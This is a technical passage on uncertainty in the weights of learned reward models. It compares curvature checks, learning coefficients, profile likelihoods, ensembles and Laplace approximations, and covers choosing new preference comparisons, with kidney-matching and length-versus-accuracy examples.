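The remaining eigenvalues need not form a clear group. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, computed Fisher spectra for all 144 components of the language model Pythia-1B at 154 points in its training, using a task in which the model has to close nested brackets. They found no gap between constrained and unconstrained directions. They counted a direction as constrained if its curvature exceeded a cut-off, and lowering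 that cut-off from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ in their units raised the count roughly fifteenfold. Any count of a network's "effective parameters" thus depends heavily on the cut-off. Pythia-1B is not a reward model, but there is little reason to expect a cleaner spectrum from a reward model built on a similar network.

The size of the eigenvalues also depends on how the analyst writes the parameters. In the adapter example, the nonzero eigenvalue rises from 27 to 2,160 without any change in the predictions. Laurent Dinh and colleagues made this argument about ReLU networks in 2017 to challenge the idea that a flat minimum indicates good generalization. Measuring each change relative to the factor's current size removes the problem here, giving eigenvalues of 0 and 43 in every row. Ji and colleagues similarly measure changes in multiples of the typical weight in each matrix, and they list their fixed choice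 of coordinates as a limitation.

### The local learning coefficient

Curvature can also miss constraints altogether. Suppose the vote is 30 to 30, so the best fit is ab = 0. Near a = b = 0 the deviance is about 15a²b², so every entry of the Hessian is zero at that point. The votes exclude any setting in which both factors are larger than about 0.71, but an analyst who relied on the Hessian there would conclude that the votes provide no information about the factors.

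Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models of this kind, replaces curvature with a volume. Let K be the increase in average loss as the parameters move away from their trained values. The local learning coefficient λ describes how fast the set of nearly equivalent parameters shrinks as the tolerance ε falls:

volume of the region where K < ε ≈ constant × ε^λ

sometimes with an additional logarithmic factor. If the loss is quadratic, λ is half the rank of the Hessian. The definition also works if the loss is not quadratic.

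| Loss near the minimum | Parameters | Half the Hessian's rank | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| (u + v)² | 2 | ½ | ½ |
| u⁴ | 1 | 0 | ¼ |
| u²v² | 2 | 0 | ½ |

The last row has the same form as the adapter after a tied vote. In the square where u and v run from −1 to 1, the region with u²v² < ε has area 4√ε × (1 + log(1/√ε)), which gives λ = ½ and a logarithmic factor. The coefficient λ correctly corresponds to one constraint, where the Hessian shows none. Any smooth, invertible change of parameters leaves λ the same.

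λ leaves out most of what an analyst needs to interpret a reward, though. It is one number for a whole model or component, so it does not identify which reward differences the data constrain. It also describes the shape of the average loss, so its theoretical value is the same whether 60 people vote or 6,000. It is therefore closer to a measure of structural identifiability than of practical identifiability.

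The learning coefficient is also hard to estimate in a large network. The standard method uses a random sampler to draw parameter values near the trained ones, then averages their loss. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that the sampler is not guaranteed to converge, and that tuning it can take a lot of computation when the true value is unknown. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), the estimate for one small network was 157 ± 57, and sampler settings from another network did not carry over to it. Restricting the sampler to one block of the network gave a much steadier 147 ± 2, but the estimate for a single inactive unit was negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient.

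Models with known learning coefficients could help calibrate the sampler. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses u² and u²v² as test cases. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) derives exact coefficients for a model with matrix factors A and B, much like an adapter, but leaves testing the sampler against them to future work.

Ji and colleagues found a more basic problem in Pythia-1B. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near the trained model. When they used settings that preserved the predictions, the non-quadratic correction was typically about 0.03% of the estimate, so the coefficient added almost nothing to the Fisher information in that region. They mention that other researchers have applied the method to a reward model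 with 9 billion parameters, but it would be unwise to read much into the resulting estimate without this kind of check.

### Outputs to profile

The reward difference between two given answers to one prompt is the simplest candidate:

D = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Swapping units, rescaling them or transforming an adapter leaves D unchanged, and the prompt's arbitrary constant cancels.

An analyst who wants something closer to a weight can profile a feature's average effect. Take a fixed list of m answers and edit each one to change only the feature, for example by turning a paragraph into a list with the same content. The quantity is then

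E = (1/m) Σ [r(prompt, edited answer) − r(prompt, original answer)]

E depends on the list and on how clean the edits are, so a report should publish both. Even if the interval for E is narrow, the feature could still help in some answers and hurt in others.

Holding an output fixed is harder than holding a weight fixed. *Prediction Intervals and Confidence Regions for Symbolic Regression Models* (2022) handles small formulas by rewriting them so that the prediction becomes a parameter. For the curve y = θ₀ exp(θ₁x), the prediction y₀ at x₀ can replace θ₀, because θ₀ = y₀ exp(−θ₁x₀). The analyst then profiles y₀ in the usual way.

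The same idea works for a reward model with a linear head. Let g be the difference between the two answers' final activations, and let v be an unrestricted list of head weights. Using the weights

w = v + g × (c − v·g) / (g·g)

makes w·g equal to c whatever v is, as long as g isn't zero. Training can then adjust v and the network underneath it while the reward difference stays at c. If the network changes, g has to be recalculated at every step. For a feature's average effect, g is the average activation difference over the list of edits.

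A simpler alternative is to add the penalty ρ(D − c)² to the loss and train as usual. The fitted D will differ slightly from c, so the analyst should plot the deviance, computed without the penalty, against the fitted D. All parameter settings with the same D have the same penalty, so a fully optimized model has the highest likelihood available at that D.

### A procedure

1. Fix the quantity, the training recipe and the range of values to test.
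2. Train the model from several random starts with nothing held, and keep the fit with the highest log-likelihood.
3. Hold the quantity at a value c and retrain from several starts. Include the free fit and the solution for the neighbouring value of c among them.
4. Keep the best of these fits and compute its deviance from the free fit, using the total log-likelihood over all comparisons.
5. If a deviance is negative, the held fit has beaten the free one. Continue training the free model from that solution and recompute the whole curve.
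6. Add starts wherever the curve jumps or comes close to the threshold.

Profiling one reward difference takes 55 training runs: five starts at each of ten held values, plus five runs with the difference left free. This is feasible for a small head on fixed activations but takes a lot of compute for a full language model.

Precision is a bigger obstacle than compute. Training software usually reports the average loss per comparison. A deviance of 3.84 is a drop of 1.92 in the total log-likelihood, which raises the average loss by about 0.00003 when there are 62,000 comparisons. Two runs that differ only in random seed may easily differ by more than that. The threshold of 3.84 is also only a convention in a model with this many parameters.

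### A failed refit makes a loose quantity look fixed

Training can fall short of the best attainable likelihood in both the free fit and the held one. Each shortfall enters the result with its own sign:

reported deviance = true deviance + 2 × (shortfall of held fit) − 2 × (shortfall of free fit)

Once the free fit is good, any remaining fitting error makes the interval too narrow, because a poor refit raises the deviance.

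A single ReLU unit shows this. Suppose the reward difference in the 50-to-10 vote is v × ReLU(u). We hold v at 1 and refit u. Starting from u = 0.5, the optimizer reaches u = 1.61 and the deviance is zero. Starting from u = −0.5, the unit's output and derivative are both zero, so u never changes, the model predicts an even split, and the deviance is 29.1. If we used only that start, we would seem to have strong evidence against v = 1. If half of all random starts are negative, five starts will all fail about 3% of the time.

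Sun and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that training a neural reward model reaches the global minimum. Their guarantee for the predicted preference probabilities holds only if the training loss ends close to that minimum. A profile likelihood needs it to end even closer, because its conclusions depend on differences of one or two units in the total log-likelihood.

A wide interval is easier to trust than a narrow one. If two trained networks fit the comparisons equally well, but one puts A ahead by 2 and the other puts B ahead by 1, the pair shows that the data don't determine the difference. Only a better unconstrained fit could overturn that result. A narrow interval means that the search found no such networks, so it is only as convincing as the search. One way to test the search is to simulate preferences from a network for which the quantity is known to be weakly determined,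 and check whether the search produces a wide interval.

### Early stopping and penalties

If a network can give any reward to any answer, a single vote for A over B excludes only reward differences below −1.76, and the data exclude no difference between two answers that nobody compared. Finite intervals come from limits on the network, such as its architecture, penalties and early stopping.

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023), in *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence intervals for neural networks*, build these limits into the definition of the confidence interval by maximizing the likelihood only over parameters that a given training procedure can reach. The interval contains the outputs this procedure could have produced while still explaining the data well. In a toy classification problem with 60 data points, a tenfold stronger penalty gave narrower intervals. They warn that the intervals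 will be wrong if the penalty is so strong that the training procedure cannot reach the true function.

Their method needs only two extra networks for each interval. To find the upper limit, they copy the trained network and retrain the copy on the original's predictions plus one artificial data point that pulls the output of interest upwards. They then mix the outputs of the two networks in different proportions and record the likelihood of each mixture. A second copy, pulled downwards, gives the lower limit. For a reward model, the artificial data point could be an extra vote for A over B.

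The mixtures save a lot of training, but a mixture may not be the best-fitting network with that output. If a better one exists, the deviance is too high and the interval too narrow, as with any failed refit. Sluijterman and colleagues report that repeating the procedure gives slightly different intervals, especially with large datasets, where small changes in the fit greatly change the deviance. Their tests used toy data and small image classifiers, so they do not show how the method would perform on a language model.

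Stopping early causes a separate problem for both checks because the trained model is not at a maximum. In the vote of ten to none, the log-likelihood is still rising if the optimizer stops at a reward difference of 3. Measured from that point, the deviance at 4 is −0.6, which means that 4 fits the data better than the supposed best fit. The Hessian check uses a parabola that assumes a slope of zero at the stopping point, but the slope there is 0.47.

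The free and held models should therefore be trained with the same penalties and for the same amount of training, and the analyst should include those penalties in both objectives when comparing them. The resulting interval reflects the training procedure as well as the data. Repeating the calculation with a weaker penalty or a longer run shows how much the interval's width depends on these settings.

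*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) divides the error of a neural reward model into one part from the random sample of comparisons and another from the network's limited capacity. A profile that holds the training procedure constant addresses only the first part, because every refit uses the same kind of network.

### A demonstration with differential equations

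There seems to be no published profile-likelihood study of a language-model reward model, although a short search could have missed one. Liu and colleagues describe confidence intervals for reward differences, but the methods they review reuse tools from regression on feature differences.

The closest demonstration comes from biology. Loman and Baker (2026), in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, studied equations in which a small neural network replaces one unknown function. They considered identifiability tests on the network's weights uninformative, so they profiled the named parameters outside the network instead, refitting all the weights each time. For each problem, they drew between 100 and 400 random starts and ran two optimizers in sequence, the first for 10,000 to 100,000 iterations. They used the usual cut-off, a drop of 1.92 in log-likelihood.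 The data were synthetic, and no network had more than 12 hidden units.

To find out whether the data fixed the unknown function itself, they usually collected 100 to 200 fits that explained the data at least as well as the true model did, and measured how far apart the fitted functions were. In the first example, a molecule promotes its own production and decays at rate d:

rate of change of X = A(X) − dX

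When a network represented A, the data could not determine d, because raising d by 0.1 and adding 0.1 × X to A gives exactly the same behaviour. The average distance between fitted functions was 3.98, compared with 0.03 when the researchers specified the form of A and estimated only its constants.

A reward model can have the same defect. Suppose a developer wants an interpretable length weight, w, and writes the reward as w × length plus the output of a network that also reads the answer. The network can represent length too, so it can offset any change in w. This makes w structurally non-identifiable, even though the effect of adding a sentence to a given answer may be well determined.

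Loman and Baker next added a second molecule, Y, which made the model structurally identifiable. The table shows the average distance between fitted functions, with measurements at 20 time points.

| Measurements | Known form for the function | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| X only, 10% noise | 1.01 | 8.70 |
| X and Y, 10% noise | 0.0006 | 0.129 |
| X and Y, 30% noise | 0.0006 | 0.161 |

Measuring Y reduced the spread of the network fits by a factor of 67, and tripling the noise then had little effect. With X alone, both models needed 80 measurements and 1% noise to recover the function. The profile of d was wide in the same cases where the fitted functions disagreed. This does not hold in general. In a model of an insect population, the two measures did not improve together as the data got better.

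Restricting the network also helped. In a chain of four molecules with only the last one measured, an unrestricted network gave an average distance of about 4 × 10¹³. Requiring the function to decrease reduced this to 7.4, and adding the function's true upper and lower bounds reduced it to 0.7. A reward model could include similar restrictions, such as that correcting a factual error never lowers the reward, but the narrower interval would then depend on the restriction being true.

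Their epidemic example gives the best argument for using a neural network, because the network's flexibility avoided bias with little loss of precision. Four models reproduced the observed infections closely. One of them assumed the wrong formula for how infections spread, and its profile for the recovery rate was narrow but centred away from the true value. The profile from the model with a neural network was almost as narrow and was consistent with the true value.

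These results show that refitting a network inside a profile is practical at a small scale. They do not show whether it is reliable with a billion weights and one vote per comparison. Loman and Baker also caution that close agreement between fits does not prove that the data determine the function, because the optimizer may be unable to reach other good solutions.

### Ensembles

The most common substitute is to train several reward models and use the standard deviation of their rewards as the uncertainty. This takes much less compute than profiling when there are many answers to assess, because the same models can be used for all of them. But models that differ only in their random starts can agree even when limited data leave the reward uncertain. In the vote of five to one, every start leads to the same reward difference of 1.61, so the standard deviation is zero, while the likelihood-based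 interval runs from −0.22 to 4.56. Training each model on a resampled dataset would address this, though resampling has its own problems with only six votes.

In flat directions, the spread of the ensemble reflects its members' starting points. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that can keep the members different by pulling each one towards its own random start. It also pulls all the rewards towards zero, because arbitrary constants would otherwise inflate the standard deviations. Both choices are sensible, but part of the reported uncertainty then comes from the settings.

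Ensemble members can also agree where there are no data. Sluijterman and colleagues found that ten networks gave intervals far too narrow in the gap between two groups of data points, because all of them filled the gap in much the same way. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained five reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The ensemble's uncertainty was about the same for ordinary chat as for mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text, all of which were unlike its training data. Averaging the five still improved accuracy on a standard benchmark from 82.9% to 84.8%, so an ensemble can be useful even if its spread is a poor guide to uncertainty.

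### Last-layer Laplace approximations

A Laplace approximation treats the uncertainty in the parameters as a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of the Hessian, where the Hessian includes the prior's curvature. For reward models, researchers usually apply it to the linear head and treat the rest of the network as fixed. This is the curvature check from the kidney survey, with the network's activations in place of the attributes, and it requires only one trained model.

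The approximation leaves out any uncertainty about the activations. If a developer starts from a network already trained on 26 million preference pairs, as in some of the *RewardUQ* experiments, the head's standard errors are computed as if everything learned from those pairs were certain. The approximation's intervals are also symmetric, like those from the Hessian, and in directions the comparisons never tested, their width comes from the prior.

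The version in *RewardUQ* simplifies further by dropping the factor p(1 − p) from each comparison, which makes the matrix easier to update. Since this factor is at most 0.25, dropping it overstates the information in the data at least fourfold and, ignoring the effect of the prior, makes the standard errors at most half their correct size. For comparisons on which 95% of people agree, they are too small by a factor of about 4.6. The benchmark then multiplies the standard errors by a separate constant to get its bounds, so the bounds are not 95% intervals.

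### What the benchmark measures

*RewardUQ* compares four methods: 20 small networks on fixed activations, 8 low-rank adapters, a Laplace approximation for a linear head, and dropout, which measures how much one trained model's rewards vary when random units are switched off. The experiments use three preference datasets with about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, and language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The test questions come from a separate benchmark.

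The Laplace head had the highest score in most settings but fell behind the small networks on one dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and the two methods that use fixed activations gained most from a model already trained to predict preferences. These results can help a developer who wants to flag doubtful rewards choose a starting model.

The benchmark does not test whether an interval contains the true reward difference, which is unknown for real answers. Its score favours models that are confident when right and unconfident when wrong. Its calibration measure penalizes bounds only when the average outcome in a group of predictions falls outside them, so bounds of 0% and 100% for every comparison would incur no penalty.

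The benchmark also computes bounds for each answer separately, then combines the extremes to get the range for a pair's reward difference. This can greatly exaggerate the uncertainty about the difference. Suppose each reward has a standard deviation of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The difference then has a standard deviation of 0.45, so its two-standard-deviation range is ±0.9. Combining separate two-standard-deviation bounds gives ±4. An analyst with an ensemble can avoid this by computing the reward difference within each member before measuring the spread.

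Analysts can use these less compute-intensive methods to screen many pairs, and reserve profiles for the few reward differences that an interpretation depends on. If ensemble members with nearly equal total log-likelihoods rank the two answers in a pair differently, that is evidence that the data only weakly determine the reward difference, and the analyst can skip the profile. If they rank the answers the same way, the profile is still worth running, because it searches specifically for a network that ranks them differently.

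## Whether a loose parameter changes the decision, and which comparisons would fix it

A weight with a wide interval may still be known well enough for the decision at hand. An analyst can apply Skalse and colleagues' condition for harmless ambiguity to limited data by checking every reward function whose deviance is below the threshold. If they all rank the same option first, the choice is safe even though some weights are loose.

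### Matching kidneys with nearly equal scores

Freedman and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the patient scores from their survey. Their matching program first finds Q, the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney, without considering their profiles. Then, among the sets of swaps that treat at least Q patients, it picks the one with the highest total score.

The simulation covered five years of daily matching and was run 20 times with the scores and 20 times without. Both versions matched about 61.7% of patients. With the scores, the program matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom profile. The scores mainly affected hard-to-match pairs, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

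They then replaced the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order. The survey scores fall from 1 to 0.236, then 0.103, and eventually 0.003, while the replacements fall only from 1 to 0.999, then 0.998, and eventually 0.993. The replacements hardly changed how often the program matched each profile, and other sets of scores with the same order hardly changed it either.

The two-step rule largely explains this result. Because the first step fixes the number of patients, the scores only decide between groups of the same size. If two groups differ in only one patient, any scores with the same order pick the same group. If they differ in two or more, the sizes of the scores can matter. For example, if one group contains the patients ranked first and last and the other contains those ranked second and third, the survey scores favour the first group by 1.003 to 0.339, but the replacement scores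 favour the second by 1.997 to 1.993. Such cases were evidently too rare in the simulations, or too evenly balanced, to affect the overall proportions.

### A rule that depends on the sizes

The sizes would matter much more if the program could treat one patient instead of two whenever that patient had the higher score. Freedman and colleagues reject such a rule because nobody in the survey chose between different numbers of patients. The table shows what the rule would do in two cases.

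| One patient | Two patients | Separate scores | Attribute-based scores | Nearly equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | Both 30, light drinkers, cancer | 1 to 0.47: treat one | 1 to 0.58: treat one | 1 to 1.998: treat two |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | One 70, light drinker, healthy; one 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 0.103 to 0.106: treat two | 0.132 to 0.127: treat one | 0.998 to 1.993: treat two |

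In the second case, even the two published fits disagree. In the attribute-based fit, the one patient's score is 1.04 times the combined score of the other two, with a 95% interval from 0.96 to 1.12. The votes therefore don't determine what the rule would do, although every weight has a standard error below 0.06.

In the first case, the attribute-based ratio is 1.72, with an interval from 1.57 to 1.88, so the rule would clearly treat one patient despite sampling error. But the scores measure how reliably people choose one patient over another, and the rule uses them as if they measured how much each transplant is worth. More votes of the same kind would make the ratio more precise but wouldn't justify that use.

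### Testing a decision

For any choice between two options, the quantity to profile is the margin:

margin = reward of the chosen option − reward of the alternative

If the whole interval for the margin is above zero, the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. If there are several alternatives, the analyst checks the margin over each.

In a variant of the earlier example, the 2,000 comparisons between long and short answers have accuracy as the second feature instead of lists, and the longer answer is nearly always the more accurate one. The best-fit weights are 0.41 for length and 0 for accuracy. Moving along the loose direction to the edge of the 95% interval changes them to 0.12 and 0.27.

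| Choice | Margin at the best fit | Margin at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Long and accurate over short and inaccurate | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Long and inaccurate over short and accurate | 0.41 | −0.15 |

Moving along the loose direction leaves the first choice unchanged but reverses the second. The harm from a wrong choice is also worth checking. A margin of −0.15 means about 54% of people would prefer the short, accurate answer, so a single mistake does little harm. But a chatbot trained on this reward would repeat the mistake in every answer where length and accuracy conflict.

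### Why strong optimization finds loose directions

Training a language model against a reward changes which answers it produces. If training fully optimizes the expected reward minus τ times the divergence from the starting model, the result is

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / τ)

Overestimating an answer's reward therefore raises its probability exponentially. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting model's answers has a feature that people slightly dislike, with a true weight of −0.1. About 20 of 10,000 comparisons will then include an answer with this feature. These comparisons provide a curvature of about 20 × 0.25 = 5, so the estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.45.

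The estimate will be too high by at least 0.5 about 13% of the time. If it is 0.4 instead of −0.1, and τ is 0.1, as in the experiments by Feng and colleagues, the feature's odds rise by a factor of exp(4), or 55. Its share of the answers goes from 0.1% to about 5%. An estimate of 0.9 would raise the share to 89%. Only about 1% of estimates are that far off, but a model may have hundreds of rare features. Underestimates do less damage here, because they only make a rare feature rarer.

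Accuracy on held-out comparisons would barely reveal the error, because only 0.2% of them involve the feature. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) notes that preference datasets typically consist of answers the model gave before reinforcement learning. The optimized model can produce very different answers.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives a simple example with two actions. One has a very slightly higher estimated reward, but its estimate is much more uncertain. Choosing the other action is more reasonable, but standard methods pick the uncertain one because they treat the estimates as exact.

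A common remedy is to optimize the lowest plausible reward instead of the best estimate. In a linear reward model, the lowest reward difference among all weights with a deviance of at most 3.84 is approximately

d · ŵ − 1.96 √(dᵀH⁻¹d)

where ŵ is the best fit. This is the lower end of the curvature-based interval. For the rare feature with an estimated weight of 0.4, it is −0.48, so training would avoid the feature.

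Liu and colleagues apply this idea by choosing, from several answers to a prompt, the one with the highest lower bound on its reward. Their guarantee requires the comparisons to cover the best answers well, but not every possible answer. But a lower bound on a single answer's reward is risky because both the reward and its standard error depend on where the analyst sets zero. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids this by maximizing the improvement over a reference model, under the least favourable reward model in a likelihood-based confidence set, so any constant shared by all answers to a prompt cancels.

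This kind of caution protects the decision but leaves the weight just as loose. It can also keep a developer from using a feature that people like, and only new data can show whether they do.

### Choosing the next comparison

Raue and colleagues suggest using the profile to plan new measurements. Each point on a profile is a full set of refitted parameters, so an analyst can compute what each set predicts for any possible measurement. A measurement is most useful where these predictions differ most, and the size of the difference shows how precise the measurement has to be. The analyst can then simulate the new data and recompute the profile before making the measurement.

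*Experimental Design for Parameter Estimation of Gene Regulatory Networks* (Steiert, Raue and colleagues, 2012) describes using this rule in a contest where teams spent a virtual budget on simulated experiments. The three gene networks had 29, 35 and 49 unknown parameters. Steiert and Raue's team gave priority to parameters whose uncertainty most affected the predictions the contest required, which is a form of the decision test. When one experiment couldn't determine a parameter, they sometimes spent part of the budget on measuring it directly. Their entry won the award for best performance.

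The same rule works for length and accuracy. At the two ends of the 95% interval for the length weight, the refitted weights are (0.12, 0.27) and (0.70, −0.28). The table shows what each pair predicts for four possible comparisons and the expected effect of 200 extra votes on each comparison.

| Comparison | Predicted share for the first answer | Determinant multiplied by | New standard error for length |
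|---|---|---|---|
| Long and accurate, short and inaccurate | 60% or 60% | 1.1 | 0.146 |
| Long and inaccurate, short and accurate | 46% or 73% | 5.0 | 0.069 |
| Long and short, equally accurate | 53% or 67% | 2.0 | 0.103 |
| Accurate and inaccurate, equally long | 57% or 43% | 2.1 | 0.107 |

The standard error is 0.146 before the extra votes. Extra votes on the first comparison, which makes up nearly all of the original data, hardly reduce it. Extra votes on the second, which sets length against accuracy, more than halve it, although they add only 10% to the number of votes.

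The third column uses the D-optimal criterion, which considers all the weights at once. A D-optimal design chooses the comparisons that maximize

det [ Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ ]

The volume of the confidence region is proportional to one over the square root of this determinant, so multiplying the determinant by five shrinks the region by a factor of 2.2. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz that, if all comparisons are equally noisy, a D-optimal design also minimizes the variance of the least certain reward difference among the candidates. Changing a feature's units multiplies every design's determinant by the same factor, so the D-optimal design stays the same, but the E-optimal design, which maximizes the smallest eigenvalue, can change.

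The probabilities p depend on the weights, which the analyst doesn't know yet. Shen and colleagues use the current model's predictions and add the information from past comparisons. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) instead uses a matrix that doesn't depend on the parameters, so a poor first estimate can't distort the design.

*Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* argues that criteria based on the Fisher information are inaccurate when parameters are non-identifiable, so it chooses experiments by the width of the profile interval. For later rounds, it suggests taking two parameter sets that both fit the data and designing an experiment to make their predictions differ as much as possible. In a linear reward model with a finite best fit, Fisher information and profile width usually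 lead to the same comparisons, as they do in the table. The objection matters more for separated data, where the estimated p(1 − p) and the curvature both go to zero.

### Recent methods for preference data

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on two datasets, using language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two rules from classical experimental design, applied to the reward model's final layer, gave the best and most stable results overall. Two simpler rules have obvious weaknesses. Choosing the pairs with the smallest predicted reward difference can select near-duplicates, and choosing those with the largest can select pairs on which nearly everyone agrees.

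PILAF, Feng and colleagues' method for generating the answers, draws half of the pairs from the current model as usual. In the other half, one answer comes from a version of the model pushed further from the starting model, and the other from a version pulled back towards it. Their theory shows that this makes the estimates most precise in the directions that most affect the training objective.

The PILAF experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model, with another reward model standing in for the annotators. In the iterative version, which collects new preferences between rounds of training, PILAF matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training and labelling. Its final reward was −9.80, with a divergence of 25.0 from the starting model, compared with −10.16 and 35.2 for ordinary sampling. Generating the answers takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary sampling.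 The simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the experiment doesn't show how large the saving would be with human annotators.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, start from the fact that generating answers is cheap and labelling them is expensive. They generate many answers per prompt and label only the most useful pairs. They prove that, with n labels, the shortfall of the trained model from the best possible one is roughly proportional to

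(1/n) × trace(I Σ⁻¹)

Here Σ measures how well the chosen pairs cover each direction in parameter space, and I measures how strongly each direction affects the trained model's answers. A loose direction that doesn't affect the answers adds nothing to the trace.

This can reverse the D-optimal criterion's ranking of the comparisons. If the chatbot only produces answers that are long and accurate or short and inaccurate, only the sum of the two weights matters. The 200 votes that set length against accuracy would multiply the determinant by five but leave the variance of the sum unchanged. Using 200 votes on the first comparison in the table would reduce that variance by 9%.

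In simulations with 200 prompts and 16 answers to each, the design's shortfall was 4% to 44% smaller than that of Dope, an earlier design method, and 58% to 61% smaller than that of a one-batch version of ActiveDPO, another method. Han and colleagues also used the design to select 50% or 60% of 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model. According to an AI judge, its answers won more often than those of a model trained on an arbitrary subset of the same size. An arbitrary subset is a weak baseline, so the simulations are better evidence that the design outperforms other methods.

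The method has to compute I from the starting model because the best possible model is unknown. Han and colleagues prove that this works well if the two models are close. Their result is less reassuring when training moves the model far from its starting point, which is also when loose directions are most dangerous.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, address the cost of tracking uncertainty in a neural reward model. They restrict the uncertainty to 200 directions in parameter space and update it after every answer. The next question is the one whose answer should provide the most information about the parameters:

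expected information = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the parameters were known

If the two ends of the profile in the length and accuracy example were equally likely, one vote between a long, inaccurate answer and a short, accurate one would provide about 0.05 bits of information about which end is right. A vote between a long, accurate answer and a short, inaccurate one would provide less than a thousandth of that.

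Across 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, the method predicted held-out preferences as well as or better than four alternatives, and ran about five times as fast as an ensemble. But controllers trained on reward models from the active methods all performed about equally well, so the better predictions made little difference to the final decisions. None of the methods did well with labels from a crowd of annotators. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach would work for very large reward models. Because of the restriction, a loose direction outside the chosen 200 would also look perfectly determined.

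### What more comparisons cannot repair

No choice of pairs can fix a structural non-identifiability, because the predictions along the profile are the same for every pair that annotators could see. Other defects remain even though the predictions differ along the profile.

| Defect | Why more of the same comparisons don't help | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Each prompt has its own constant | It cancels whenever both answers have the same prompt | Ratings, or comparisons across prompts |
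| Reward size and annotator reliability are both unknown | Choices depend only on their product | Reward differences of known size |
| All the answers to a prompt are near-duplicates | Their feature differences are close to zero | More varied answers |
| An unmeasured feature accompanies a measured one | The weight includes the effects of both | Edited answers that change one feature |
| People don't choose as the model assumes | The fit approaches a compromise | A different model |

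Shen and colleagues found that allowing comparisons across prompts made labelling significantly more efficient, though annotators may find it hard to say whether a good recipe is better than a good proof.

Near-duplicates are easy to overlook when there are many comparisons. Han and colleagues point out that with near-duplicates, some directions can't be learned however many comparisons a developer collects. A developer can check for this problem before labelling because it depends only on the answers' features.

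If the model is wrong, a selection rule that favours some pairs can change the estimate, as the mix of pairs did in the earlier example with uneven attention. An analyst can check for this by keeping a random sample of pairs alongside the selected ones and comparing the weights each set gives.

The kidney rule that trades one patient against two needs a different question, one that asks people to choose between treating one patient and treating two others, with varied profiles on each side. Their answers would show how much they care about the number of patients, which none of the 8,092 choices in the survey can show.
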